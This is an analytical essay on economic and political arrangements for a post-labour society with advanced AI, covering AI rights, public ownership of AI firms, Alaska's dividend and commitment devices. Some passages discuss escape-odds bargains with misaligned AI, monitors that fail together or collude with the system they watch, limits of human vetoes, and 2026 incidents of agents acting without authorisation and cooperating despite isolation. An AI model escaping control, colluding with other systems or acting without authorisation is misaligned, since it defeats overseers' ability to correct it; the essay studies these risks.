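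Drago and Laine's proposal to ban AI systems from owning assets would avoid these problems, but it would also rule out the independent trade that Salib and Goldstein's peace depends on. Even with A-corps, funding a basic income through very high taxes would leave AI systems with little to gain from trading.

### Could legal rights make AI more dangerous?

An AI system that can earn money can spend it on weapons, political influence or research that makes it more capable. Salib and Goldstein would therefore combine rights with duties, such as disclosing how it uses computing power or getting human approval before improving itself. Violations would carry severe penalties even if they had not yet caused harm. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems a right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private, and they take no firm position on the right to vote.

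They accept that rights could merely delay a war until the AI was certain to win it. But they think rights are much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, because in their model war is practically certain without them.

Whether granting rights makes people safer depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose people have a 50% chance of winning a war now, but only a 1% chance after the AI has spent ten years trading and growing stronger. If war is certain without rights, people lose half the time, so rights are worth granting if they reduce the chance of war to 50% or less. But if people could control the AI well enough to keep the chance of war at 20% without rights, they would lose only 10% of the time. Rights would then have to reduce the chance of war to about 10% to be equally safe.

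*Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum essay, compares AI control with giving AI systems more autonomy. Control, which researchers such as Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris advocate, is meant to prevent misaligned systems from escaping or undermining safety measures. The alternative is to give AI systems the autonomy they ask for and gradually bring them into the legal system, with rights to own themselves and make contracts. People could also start with control and extend rights as they learned more about the systems, though an AI under tight control might doubt that it would ever get them.

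A more limited bargain would reward an AI for admitting that its goals differ from those of its makers. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 10% chance of escaping, that escape would be worth 1,000 to it, and that a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. It would do better to admit its goals in return for any reliable reward worth more than 100. People could offer computing time, so they would need to control enough computers but wouldn't need useful skills. One drawback is that well-behaved systems might invent bad intentions to collect the reward.

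### Order, values and vetoes

Beyond Singularity makes three further claims about how the Game Culture Civilization would make AI safer. The design assumes a good deal of alignment, which puts it close to the case where AI shares human aims and the form of society matters least. The claims are therefore more useful if they also hold for a partly misaligned AI.

One argument is that a superintelligence would be less likely to misjudge an orderly society. Wars often begin because the two sides disagree about their relative strength. Clear laws might also convince an AI that people intend to keep the peace. But an AI that understands a society well also knows whom to deceive and which power stations to disable. The randomness in the design would also make society harder to understand. It would probably help more if people understood the AI better.

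Beyond Singularity also suggests that it might be easier to align AI with creativity, mastery and knowledge than with profit, but acknowledges that this is speculative. Profit is easy to measure, whereas developers who wanted to train an AI to value mastery would need to find a way to score it, and the AI could learn to raise its score without valuing mastery. Non-material goals can also be harmful. Salib and Goldstein's prime-number AI pursues only knowledge, but it could still take everyone's electricity to get more of it.

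The most practical claim concerns oversight. Separate AI systems would run infrastructure, assist with games, settle disputes and criticise the other systems. Each would have a limited mandate, and some might rotate between roles. People would approve the rules of games and audit the AI systems. Special bodies, whose members might include people with technologically enhanced minds, could veto decisions that affected safety.

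Separate systems provide good protection only if they don't fail together. Suppose ten AI monitors each have a 50% chance of noticing a dangerous plan. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it about one time in a thousand. If they are copies of the same model and make the same mistakes, they will all miss it half the time. The monitors might also cooperate with the system they are supposed to monitor. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents did things their developers hadn't authorised, and in at least one, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another worked together.

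A human veto works only if people recognise a dangerous decision and can enforce their refusal. If AI systems made 10,000 important decisions a day, a committee that could study 50 of them would see 0.5%, and an AI might be choosing which ones. Beyond Singularity considers it highly uncertain whether human oversight could work against a superintelligence. It would be easier to give the committee a switch that cut the power to the data centres, because the members would only need to suspect something was wrong. But the switch would have to work without the cooperation of the AI that ran the electricity grid, and the committee would have to be willing to use it when most people's food and income depended on those data centres.

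## What could such a proposal cause that its authors did not intend?

If data centres funded a payment meant to make people secure, a committee might hesitate to switch off dangerous ones because everyone would rely on that payment for food. You can look for such unintended results in any proposal by asking what it does directly, who then has a new reason to act, and who will act before it takes effect because they expect it.

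Suppose a government announces in October that it will pay half the price of every electric car from January. The subsidy directly lowers what buyers pay, but it also gives carmakers a reason to raise their prices. The announcement itself leads people who were about to buy an electric car to wait, so sales fall before the subsidy begins, even if parliament rejects it in December.

The method produces only guesses, and it's easy to invent a plausible story for almost any effect. Each guess therefore needs a real case in which something similar happened.

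### When the regulator is also a shareholder

Public ownership of AI companies would directly give money to people and voting power to the government. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders argues that voting shares and an equal number of board seats would let the government block decisions that hurt Americans.

But owning shares in AI companies would give the government a new reason to want them to grow. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) make this objection in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*. They expect a government with shares to remove regulations, hold back the companies' competitors and encourage people to use AI even where it doesn't suit the task. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor quoted in Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*, thinks such a government might hesitate to intervene on safety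 or competition.

Suppose a regulator delays a new generation of models, and the value of AI companies permanently falls by 10%. Without a public fund, most voters would lose little. The table shows what they would lose with one, for the three fund sizes in the earlier examples. It also shows how much the delay would have to reduce each person's risk of being killed by AI to be worth the loss, if people valued each death prevented at roughly $13 million, as US regulators do.

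| Public fund | Yearly payment | Payment after the delay | Cut in risk that would justify the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 trillion (5% stakes) | $100 | $90 | 1 in 63,000 |
| $7 trillion (the Sanders fund) | $1,000 | $900 | 1 in 6,300 |
| $163 trillion (a full basic income) | $24,000 | $21,600 | 1 in 270 |

Someone who thinks the delay would cut the risk by a percentage point should support it even in the last row. But everyone would notice the smaller payment, while experts disagree about the risk. The conflict also grows as a society gets closer to being post-labour, because people without wages can't earn the missing $2,400 elsewhere.

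Companies might offer shares before anyone forces them to. Prospect suggests that Sam Altman may see 5% of OpenAI as a low price for protection from regulation. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the offer became public while the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. But Fortune (2026) reports that Altman first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025, long before that decision or the Sanders bill, so the timing is poor evidence that he was buying a favour. Even so, the officials who decide on releases would know what the shares might be worth.

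### How governments regulate what they own

The best evidence on whether governments are lenient when regulating their own property comes from environmental law. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares more than 8,000 public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. After adjusting for size and other differences, public power plants and hospitals were about one percentage point more likely than private ones to break clean-air rules in a given year. Public water utilities committed about 0.18 more violations of testing and reporting rules a year than private ones, a large difference given the average of 0.69.

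An LSE summary of the study reports that regulators were also 20% less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals than private ones for breaking the rules, though the differences in other penalties were only 1% to 3%.

Konisky and Teodoro argue that a fine on a public utility hurts the people the regulator is meant to protect. A regulator also can't credibly threaten to close a town's only water supply, and public bodies have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court cases over a dam that threatened an endangered species, and Congress then exempted the dam from the law.

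An AI company with a public shareholder would still have private owners and competitors, and it could raise its prices to pay for safety. But if the public owned half of it, half of any fine would come out of the public fund, so Congress would have a reason to listen when the company complained.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier would rather tax AI and have governments develop public AI models that private ones must compete with. They praise Apertus, a language model built by Swiss public institutions. But a government that takes 17% of AI profits in tax has much the same interest in those profits as one that owns 17% of the shares. Before 2010, for example, the US Minerals Management Service owned no shares in oil companies, but it collected royalties from offshore drilling and policed its safety. The government split up the agency after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers, largely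 because these two roles conflicted. And a public AI model would resemble Konisky and Teodoro's public utilities more closely than a private company with a public shareholder would.

Critics of public ownership often mention Norway. Prospect notes that the country still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic despite its environmental progress. Countries without an oil fund drill too, so the fund may not be the reason. Norway has also taxed carbon emissions from offshore drilling since 1991 and has strict safety rules for its rigs. A government with a stake in an industry can apparently make it operate more safely, even if shrinking it is hard. A government with AI shares might similarly accept tests before release but resist a long halt to development.

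Tech Policy Press' *Is the age of purely private-sector AI coming to an end?* recommends firewalls between the government's roles as shareholder, customer and regulator. Modern Diplomacy's *Sovereign AI, but Who Watches the State?* (2026) cites the state oil companies of Venezuela and Mexico as a warning of what happens without them. Such firewalls may be hard to build in the United States. CEPR, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Supreme Court has let the president choose who runs every federal agency except the central bank, so Trump could end up controlling the fund.

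Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* raises the opposite concern, that government approval would slow useful advances such as earlier detection of breast cancer. Either prediction could come true, depending on who held the votes and what they were rewarded for.

So far, Americans seem to want both the shares and the safety rules. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 69% of respondents supported an unnamed senator's proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. When the question named Bernie Sanders, 64% of respondents and 48% of Republicans supported it. The survey also found that 81% wanted the government to be able to block the release of a risky AI system. But only about a fifth of respondents strongly supported the unnamed senator's proposal, and the question didn't mention any drawbacks. Nobody had yet received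 a payment that safety rules could reduce.

### What Alaska's dividend did

Alaska is a good test because it has paid its residents a dividend every year since 1982 from a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue. *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?* (Peck, 2023) puts the payment at around $2,000 a person, or $3,900 for an average household.

Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, found that Alaska's cash dividend had no effect on employment but increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. They compared the state with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble Alaska before the payments began. Their explanation for the unchanged employment is that the dividend also stimulated the local economy. If some people worked less, shops and restaurants may have hired others to serve customers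 who were spending their dividends.

The larger payment in the Texas and Illinois trial did reduce employment, but the trial's 1,000 recipients were too scattered for their spending to change local demand. The Alaskan result is therefore a better guide to what happens when everyone gets money. But the $2,000 payment there is only a twelfth of the $24,000 basic income in the earlier examples, so the Alaskan result can't show how many people would give up work if they could live without it.

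The main unintended effects of Alaska's dividend have been political. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, so schools and other services depend heavily on the same oil and investment money as the dividend. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government services. A formula once tied the dividend to the fund's performance, but Fortune (2025) reports that lawmakers widely considered it unaffordable and abandoned it within the last decade. Politicians now set the amount, often near the end of budget negotiations.

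In 2026, an early draft of Alaska's budget contained no dividend, as a placeholder. A committee later voted 6–5 for more than $3,650 a person, although its leaders told the Juneau Independent that this was as implausible as paying nothing. KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026) reported that a payment of roughly $3,800 would use up nearly half of the state's $3 billion reserve. According to Sabbatini, the eventual compromise included a $1,000 dividend, $200 for energy costs and an extra $144 million for education. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) confirmed the combined $1,200 in September.

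Alaskans can live with this uncertainty because most of them have other income. Their payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, the lowest amount after inflation since the payments began, according to Juneau Empire's *$1,000 PFD approved by legislative conference committee*. If a basic income of $24,000 fell by the same proportion, people would have to live on $7,300.

This supports part of the objection to the Sanders fund, since people defend a payment once they have it, and politicians sometimes promise more than the state can afford. But the dispute in 2026 was about how much of the state's budget should go to dividends, not about relaxing the rules for oil companies. One reason may be that the fund invests around the world, so the dividend doesn't depend much on that year's oil production in Alaska. A fund that held only AI shares would tie people's payments much more closely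 to AI regulators' decisions.

### Could payments prevent a ban?

A basic income might make a ban on research into advanced AI less likely, and some people think humanity needs such a ban. In the journal Philosophy of AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argued that campaigners could use AI accidents to win support for a ban. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a reply in the same journal, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch, a large one might come too late, and there might be no warning.

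Sterri and Skjelbred put more hope in angry workers. If AI destroyed many jobs at once, trade unions and small businesses in many countries might demand that governments freeze AI at a level that could no longer threaten jobs. A freeze would also protect people from more dangerous systems, even if the protesters cared only about their jobs.

On this view, anything that softens the harm from automation could prevent the movement from forming, and Sterri and Skjelbred give a basic income as one example. They suggest it might even make sense to speed up automation in the short run, because when jobs disappear slowly, people tend to see losing theirs as a personal failure and solidarity is weaker. A basic income funded by AI profits might also turn people against a ban, because they would worry about losing the payments.

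There is some evidence that compensation calms people. In 2011, the political scientist Yotam Margalit found that US presidents lost votes where foreign competition had cost people their jobs, but lost fewer where more of these workers had received government help. But when the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health, accident and old-age insurance in the 1880s, partly to draw workers away from socialism, the Social Democrats' share of the vote still rose from 6% in 1881 to 20% in 1890. His ban on their organisations may have contributed to this rise.

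Anger also might not lead to a ban. When English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s, the government sent in the army and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Factories kept installing machines. People who lost their jobs to AI might instead demand compensation or vote for a party that blamed foreigners.

Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge several other problems. It may be wrong to let people suffer for an uncertain benefit. Skilled people without jobs might use AI to cause harm, and hardship could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make it harder for countries to agree on a ban. The plan could also fail if workers discovered that the campaigners asking for their support had wanted them to lose their jobs.

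AI might also become dangerous before it replaces many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that AI companies need successful products to keep their investors, so widespread automation should come before dangerous AI. That looks doubtful in late 2026, when several AI agents have already acted without authorisation and US unemployment is only 4%.

There may be a less cruel way to win support for strict rules, since most Americans already want the government to be able to block risky releases. In a separate June poll, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 39.9% chose a tax and dividend, the most popular policy, and 8.7% wanted the government to do nothing. But blocking one unsafe model is much milder than banning a field of research, and a ban might need the kind of anger that Sterri and Skjelbred describe.

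### Fewer people, larger payments

If a fund pays out a fixed total, excluding some people raises the payment to everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people share $30 million a year, so each gets $30,000. If 800 of them expel the other 200, each of the 800 gets $37,500. In a country of 340 million, excluding a million people would add only about $70 to a payment of $24,000, but excluding 40 million would add $3,200.

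Advanced AI would strengthen the incentive to restrict immigration. Today, employers often support immigration because they need workers. In a post-labour society, a newcomer would bring no useful labour and would be one more person to pay.

Alaska's first dividend plan would have given people $50 for each year they had lived there since 1959, so the longest residents would have received 21 times as much as a one-year resident. The US Supreme Court struck the plan down in 1982. The state still withholds dividends from people with certain criminal convictions, and in September 2026 the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division set up a process for people whose convictions a court had overturned to claim past payments.

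Some Native American tribes that share casino profits among their members have removed people from membership. The Pechanga Band in California removed more than 200 people in 2004 and 2006, ending payments reportedly worth over $100,000 a year to each adult. The tribe's leaders argued that these people lacked the required ancestry. The political scientist David Wilkins and Shelly Hulse Wilkins estimated in 2017 that around 80 tribes nationwide had removed members.

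Money can't explain every expulsion. The Nooksack tribe in Washington state had no large casino payments to protect when it expelled about 300 people in a dispute over ancestry and political control. Most of the roughly 240 tribes with gambling businesses don't appear to have expelled anyone. Large payments may therefore worsen existing disputes more often than they start new ones.

Kuwait, which provides its citizens with free healthcare, subsidies and often government jobs, has been withdrawing citizenship from many people since 2024. AFP counted more than 37,000 cases by May 2025, most of them women who had become Kuwaiti through marriage. The withdrawals would save little money, even though they look like an attempt to reduce the number of people the state has to support. Those 37,000 people made up about 2.5% of citizens, and the government promised that the women would keep their social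 benefits. The government says it is targeting fraud and illegal dual nationality, while critics see an attempt to narrow the definition of who is Kuwaiti.

Kuwait shows how quickly a state can remove people from the group it supports. The emir suspended parliament in May 2024, so no elected body could stop the removals. A post-labour society would face the same danger if it tied its basic income to citizenship and let the government decide who was a citizen.

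### What happened to Russia's vouchers

Giving people shares of their own would protect them from politicians who wanted to cut the dividend, but people can sell shares. From October 1992, Russia gave each of its roughly 148 million citizens a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies, place in an investment fund or sell. The government wanted to create millions of owners quickly, so that no later government could easily take the companies back.

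Russia was in a deep recession, and few people could tell what a share in a Soviet factory was worth. Many sold their vouchers cheaply. Others put them into investment funds, some of which collapsed or disappeared. Workers and managers could buy shares in their own companies on favourable terms, and together they held around two-thirds of the average privatised company when the programme ended in 1994. Managers then often bought out the workers or pressed them to vote with management.

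Many of Russia's most famous fortunes came from a separate scheme in 1995, not from the vouchers. A few banks lent money to the government and got large stakes in oil and metal companies in return. Russia also had weak courts and high inflation, so a country with reliable courts and a stable currency might do better.

People in a post-labour society would have less chance to recover from a bad sale than Russians who sold their privatisation vouchers too cheaply, because those Russians could still work. Someone whose only income came from shares would have nothing left after selling them and spending the money. If 10% of the remaining shareholders sold all their shares each year, half of the original shareholders would have sold within seven years.

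One solution is to forbid sales. In 1971, the US Congress gave Alaska Natives shares in new regional and village corporations and barred them from selling the shares for 20 years. Before that period ended, Congress extended the ban unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. Native families have kept ownership much more reliably than people in Russia did, but shareholders can't sell in an emergency, and the managers of a badly run corporation don't have to fear a takeover.

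### A promise that someone else will pay

Most of the effects described so far would occur after payments began. A promise of payments could have effects sooner if companies used it to justify replacing workers. Critics raised related concerns when OpenAI published its proposals for a public wealth fund in April 2026.

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that OpenAI wants governments to pay for infrastructure and protection against AI's risks, while a public fund would tie social programmes to the industry's success. He adds that OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill with audits and incident reports similar to those it now proposes. Anton Leicht, quoted in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026), called OpenAI's proposal cover for "regulatory nihilism", because the enormous changes it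 proposes won't happen by themselves.

The proposals could excuse companies from avoiding job losses, though neither critic claims this outright. Suppose a company can save $1 million by replacing 50 people, who will lose $3 million in wages before they find other jobs. If the company had to compensate them, it would keep them and perhaps buy AI that made them more productive. If the government compensates them, the company can replace them, save the $1 million, and tell its critics that nobody suffered.

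US unemployment insurance provides some evidence for this. Employers that lay off more workers pay higher insurance taxes, but only up to a limit, so others cover part of the cost of additional layoffs. In 1983, the economist Robert Topel estimated that this subsidy accounted for more than a quarter of unemployment from temporary layoffs. However, that subsidy already existed, and there is no comparable evidence that a company has automated faster because a wealth fund was proposed.

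In Verasight's June survey, 43% of respondents thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9% thought they mainly wanted to protect the public. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) cites a newspaper report that Altman has privately rejected giving the government a stake in OpenAI. If the report is true, OpenAI got publicity for an idea that it may never have to pay for.

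Some critics still found the document useful. Goldman quotes Nathan Calvin, whose organisation campaigns for AI regulation, as saying that some of the document's specific suggestions, such as audits and incident reports, were good ideas. Lucia Velasco of the Inter-American Development Bank thought OpenAI was right that governments had fallen behind, but she didn't want the company that had spoken first to have the final say too.

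A post-labour society depends on machines doing the work, so replacing workers isn't necessarily a failure. The danger is that companies will replace them years before the payments begin. Requiring companies to pay into the fund whenever they replace workers would reduce that danger, but it might discourage them from hiring people in the first place.

### Effects that would help

Some unintended effects would make AI safer. An engineer who finds a dangerous fault today may keep quiet because they need their salary. With a guaranteed income, they could afford to refuse the work or report the fault.

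People who report wrongdoing often suffer for it. In a 2010 paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged corporate fraud in the United States. Of the employees who revealed a fraud and gave their names, 82% said that the company had fired them, forced them out or changed their duties. Financial rewards seemed to encourage reporting. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the law often entitles them to part of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries.

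A basic income would be much smaller than many of those rewards and wouldn't replace a senior AI researcher's pay. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares, but $24,000 a year would have been little comfort to him when he made that choice. A basic income would matter more to the contractors who label data, test models for harmful answers or guard data centres, and who may also see problems that senior staff miss.

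Public ownership could weaken this benefit. If everyone received a dividend from AI companies, a safety report that stopped a product could cost the whole population money, and the person who made it might become unpopular with their neighbours as well as their employer. A fixed basic income would give people the same freedom without this drawback. However, public ownership might put the public's representatives on company boards, where they could learn about safety problems earlier than a regulator would. This would help only if they were willing to act on what they learned.

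### How strong is the evidence?

The table ranks the effects by how closely the evidence matches the effect in question.

| Effect | Strength of evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians fight over the size of the payment | Strong | A case in which people had no other income |
| Governments go easy on what they own or earn money from | Fairly strong | A case in which a government held AI shares |
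| People sell their shares and ownership becomes concentrated | Moderate | A case in a rich country with reliable courts |
| Companies replace more workers if someone else compensates them | Moderate for payments, weak for promises | A study of automation rather than temporary layoffs |
| Security helps people report unsafe work | Moderate for large rewards, weak for a basic income | A comparison of people with and without a basic income |
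| Recipients exclude others to raise their own payments | Weak to moderate | A way to separate money from other motives |
| Payments prevent a ban on AI research | Weak | Any example of job losses leading to a lasting ban |

The effects with the strongest evidence aren't necessarily the most harmful. Alaska's budget disputes are well documented but fairly mild, while losing the chance of a necessary ban could be catastrophic. That risk is still a poor reason to oppose a basic income, because letting people go hungry to improve the chance of a ban would do certain harm for an uncertain benefit. The case for changing how governments own AI companies is stronger, because their conflict of interest is well documented and would get worse as more people came to depend on the dividends.

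## How could the arrangement be made binding while work still has value?

Alaska's politicians cut the dividend by about 70% in three years, even though voters could punish them for it. A government that no longer needed anyone's work would find such cuts easier still. Economists call this a commitment problem, where a promise fails to persuade because whoever makes it will later be able, and tempted, to break it. Workers still have bargaining power today, but they would need to exchange it for something that will last after that power is gone.

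### Why elites gave away the vote

In nineteenth-century Britain, a small elite gave the vote to people who were likely to raise the elite's taxes. Parliament extended the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elite feared a revolution and couldn't prevent one with money alone.

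In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some periods, and the elite can respond by offering money or the vote. If these periods are frequent, the elite will have to keep paying, so the poor accept money. If they are rare, the poor know that the money will stop when the danger passes, so they accept only the vote, which lets them set taxes themselves. A well-organised working class can threaten revolution more often and is therefore less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party at the time, relied on a welfare state.

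Elites may also have extended the vote because their values changed or because they were competing for new supporters. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that such motives probably helped, particularly in extending the vote to women, but they consider the threat of revolution the main reason in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The timing also fits in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, which introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and Germany, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. The exact conditions under which the elite gives way are less settled than the basic idea, because Acemoglu and Robinson have since corrected their proposition about them, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction.

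Full automation is the extreme case, in which q falls to zero and stays there. By this reasoning, workers should ask for lasting power now and put little trust in promises of money. But in the model, nobody can take the vote back. Many coups in Latin America aimed specifically at reducing redistribution, according to Acemoglu and Robinson in *Theory of Political Transitions*. A ruler with automated police and soldiers would find a coup easier, so the vote would need protection too.

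### A bargain that both sides want

In a hypothetical economy with two periods, workers can strike in the first period to stop their employers from installing AI. If they allow it, striking in the second period has no effect. Without automation, each worker earns $40,000 per period and the owners make $20,000 per worker. Automation raises output in the second period from $60,000 to $200,000 per worker and ends wages. The owners promise each worker $60,000 in the second period in return for consenting to automation.

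| | Worker's total | Owners' total per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Workers block automation | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Automation, and the owners keep their promise | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| Automation, and the owners break their promise | $40,000 | $220,000 |

In the second period, the owners gain $60,000 per worker by breaking their promise. The workers expect this, so they block automation, and both sides end up poorer than if the owners had kept their word. The owners can't solve the problem by paying in advance, because each worker would want an extra $40,000 and the owners have only $20,000.

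The owners would keep their promise if some mechanism made breaking it cost them more than $60,000 per worker. Workers would do better to accept the deal if they thought the promise had more than a two-thirds chance of being kept. The owners gain so much from a deal that they have reason to want binding rules, but only while workers can still refuse it.

Most workers can't refuse on their own. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that just under 6% of US private-sector workers belong to unions, and that the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to belong to one. A deal with a single employer would also be hard to sustain, because a company that delays automation while its rivals go ahead loses market share (*The AI Layoff Trap*, 2026). Elections are a better place to bargain than individual workplaces because a law can bind every company at once.

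In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise until automation is far advanced and then collapse. Workers could demand the most just before the collapse, because a strike would then stop an unusually productive economy. But they would also be well paid at that point, so they would see little reason to demand anything.

### Five ways to bind a future government or owner

*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) calls the welfare state a "commitment technology" and lists three ways to make redistribution outlast the threat that produced it: the vote, constitutional social rights and automatic stabilisers (payments that rise by themselves in a recession). The table compares five devices that could protect payments in a post-labour society, using US rules where they matter.

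| Device | Who could undo it | What it would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional right to a share of output | Two-thirds of both chambers of Congress plus 38 states, or a government that ignores the courts | Years of campaigning, or an open constitutional crisis |
| Shares in people's own names | A legislature, through taxes or seizure | Compensation, or the anger of millions of owners |
| Payments triggered by labour-market measures | An ordinary majority, or officials who control the statistics | One vote, or a quiet change to the figures |
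| Independent trustees | Whoever appoints them or can rewrite their rules | Delay and bad publicity |
| Dispersed control of computing power | Anyone who can build unlocked machines or force people to give up their share of control | New chips and data centres, or coercion on a huge scale |

A constitutional right is hard to remove because any 13 states can block an amendment, but they could also block the right from being adopted. The wording also matters. Alaska's constitution protects the oil fund's principal but not the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that politicians could decide each year how much to pay. Guaranteeing a share of output would also be safer than guaranteeing a fixed sum, which would matter less as the economy grew.

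People who hold shares in their own names each have something to defend. In its June economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes expanding the capital accounts that the US government has begun to open for newborn children, first to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to everyone of working age. Anthropic notes that the accounts can currently hold only index funds, and proposes allowing shares in AI companies too.

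The accounts need time to grow. At a 5% payout, an account must hold $480,000 to provide $24,000 a year. If the account grows by 7% a year for 20 years, the government has to deposit about $124,000 at the start. If it grows by 20% a year, the deposit falls to about $12,500. Anthropic accepts that the accounts can't compensate people who lose their jobs soon.

A government can also seize accounts. Argentina nationalised its private pension accounts in 2008, when they held nearly $30 billion. Two years later, Hungary told people they would lose future state pension rights if they kept their private accounts, and nearly all gave them up. Both countries were short of money, which a rich automated country might not be, but these cases show that holding accounts in people's own names gives limited protection. Account holders might also sell too early, as many Russians did with their vouchers.

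Automatic payments avoid the need for a new law in each crisis. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek suggests a "Seed Universal Income" that would start small and grow with income that doesn't come from work. Anthropic wants longer unemployment benefits to begin automatically and at the same time in every state, because the current triggers can be late and uneven.

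The choice of measure matters because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In a country with a labour force of 160 million, 4% unemployment means 6.4 million people are out of work. If AI eliminates another 12.8 million jobs and everyone who loses one keeps looking, the rate rises to 12%. If three-quarters of those who lose their jobs give up looking, it rises to only 6.4%, and a trigger set at 10% isn't reached. Anthropic uses unemployment as its main trigger but recommends watching participation, wages and the labour share too. Politicians may also interfere with the figures. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report.

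Independent trustees could hold shares for the public or supervise an AI company. Amodei gives the example of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

Legal power isn't always enough. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and within five days agreed to take him back, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Trustees of an automated company wouldn't face a staff revolt, but they would also have no staff to support them if the chief executive ignored them.

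Dispersed control is the only one of the five that could work without courts. *The benevolence of the butcher* proposes splitting the key to AI systems among millions of people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* surveys a related idea, state-issued permits for computing power and robots. If each citizen received an equal share, companies would have to rent the permits. This would give people real control only if the machines stopped working without the permits, and engineers would have to build that in before anyone had a reason to refuse.

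The other four devices depend on judges, officials and police who obey the law even when a ruler doesn't want them to. Rules about who commands automated forces may therefore protect a basic income better than any clause about money. Amodei would put autonomous weapons under the oversight of courts and legislatures, possibly by giving judges an off switch, and would ban their use inside the country. He would also give anyone the government acts against access to AI as capable as the government's own.

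### Would people notice a breach?

A right is of little use if nobody can tell when the government has violated it. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to estimate how long officials would remain able to question decisions made by AI. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower dangers. Sahoo argues that AI systems that promote whatever gets attention would strengthen this tendency. Governments would delegate more decisions to AI to keep up, and officials would lose the skill to check those decisions, which would lead to more delegation.

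In Sahoo's model, human capacity changes each year according to

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if officials don't use their skills)

If AI makes every decision, capacity falls by 17% a year, halving in less than four years. Sahoo estimates that recovery becomes practically impossible after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years under other assumptions. Common safeguards, such as a register where people can challenge AI decisions, delay this by roughly 5 to 10 years.

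Sahoo's equation multiplies capacity each year by a number that is never greater than one, so capacity can't recover whatever decay rates are chosen. Sahoo treats the point of no return as a robust result because it appears in every scenario, but every scenario uses this equation. The decay rates come from studies of quite different things, including outsourcing, prison privatisation and memory.

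The historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo calculates that inflation-adjusted US federal spending on prevention, such as preparedness and long-term planning, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, since $150 billion was only around 5% of the 2007 budget. AI also had little effect on budgets in those years. Sahoo acknowledges that the study covers one country, that the decay rates are uncertain, and that real institutions can change suddenly, while the model assumes smooth change.

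So the dates deserve little weight, but the colonoscopy study in Poland gives some reason to take the loss of skill seriously. Sahoo proposes giving long-term institutions constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change. A government could use such a budget to pay auditors who check AI revenue and the payments to citizens. Sahoo would also require people to deliberate on the most important decisions even when AI is faster, and warns against fixing today's values in systems that outlast them. That warning applies to constitutional rules too, so it would be sensible to schedule a review of them every ten or twenty years.

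### Keeping people in work for longer

The rival strategy is to delay the end of work so that people keep their bargaining power. Amodei calls lasting job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and thinks policy should slow job losses to allow more time. He would try wage insurance, retention incentives and training first, then turn to long-term income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. He considers meaning and purpose more important than money in the end, but doesn't think policy can provide them directly.

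Anthropic's framework sets out three levels of response:

| US unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts, wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff, training grants |
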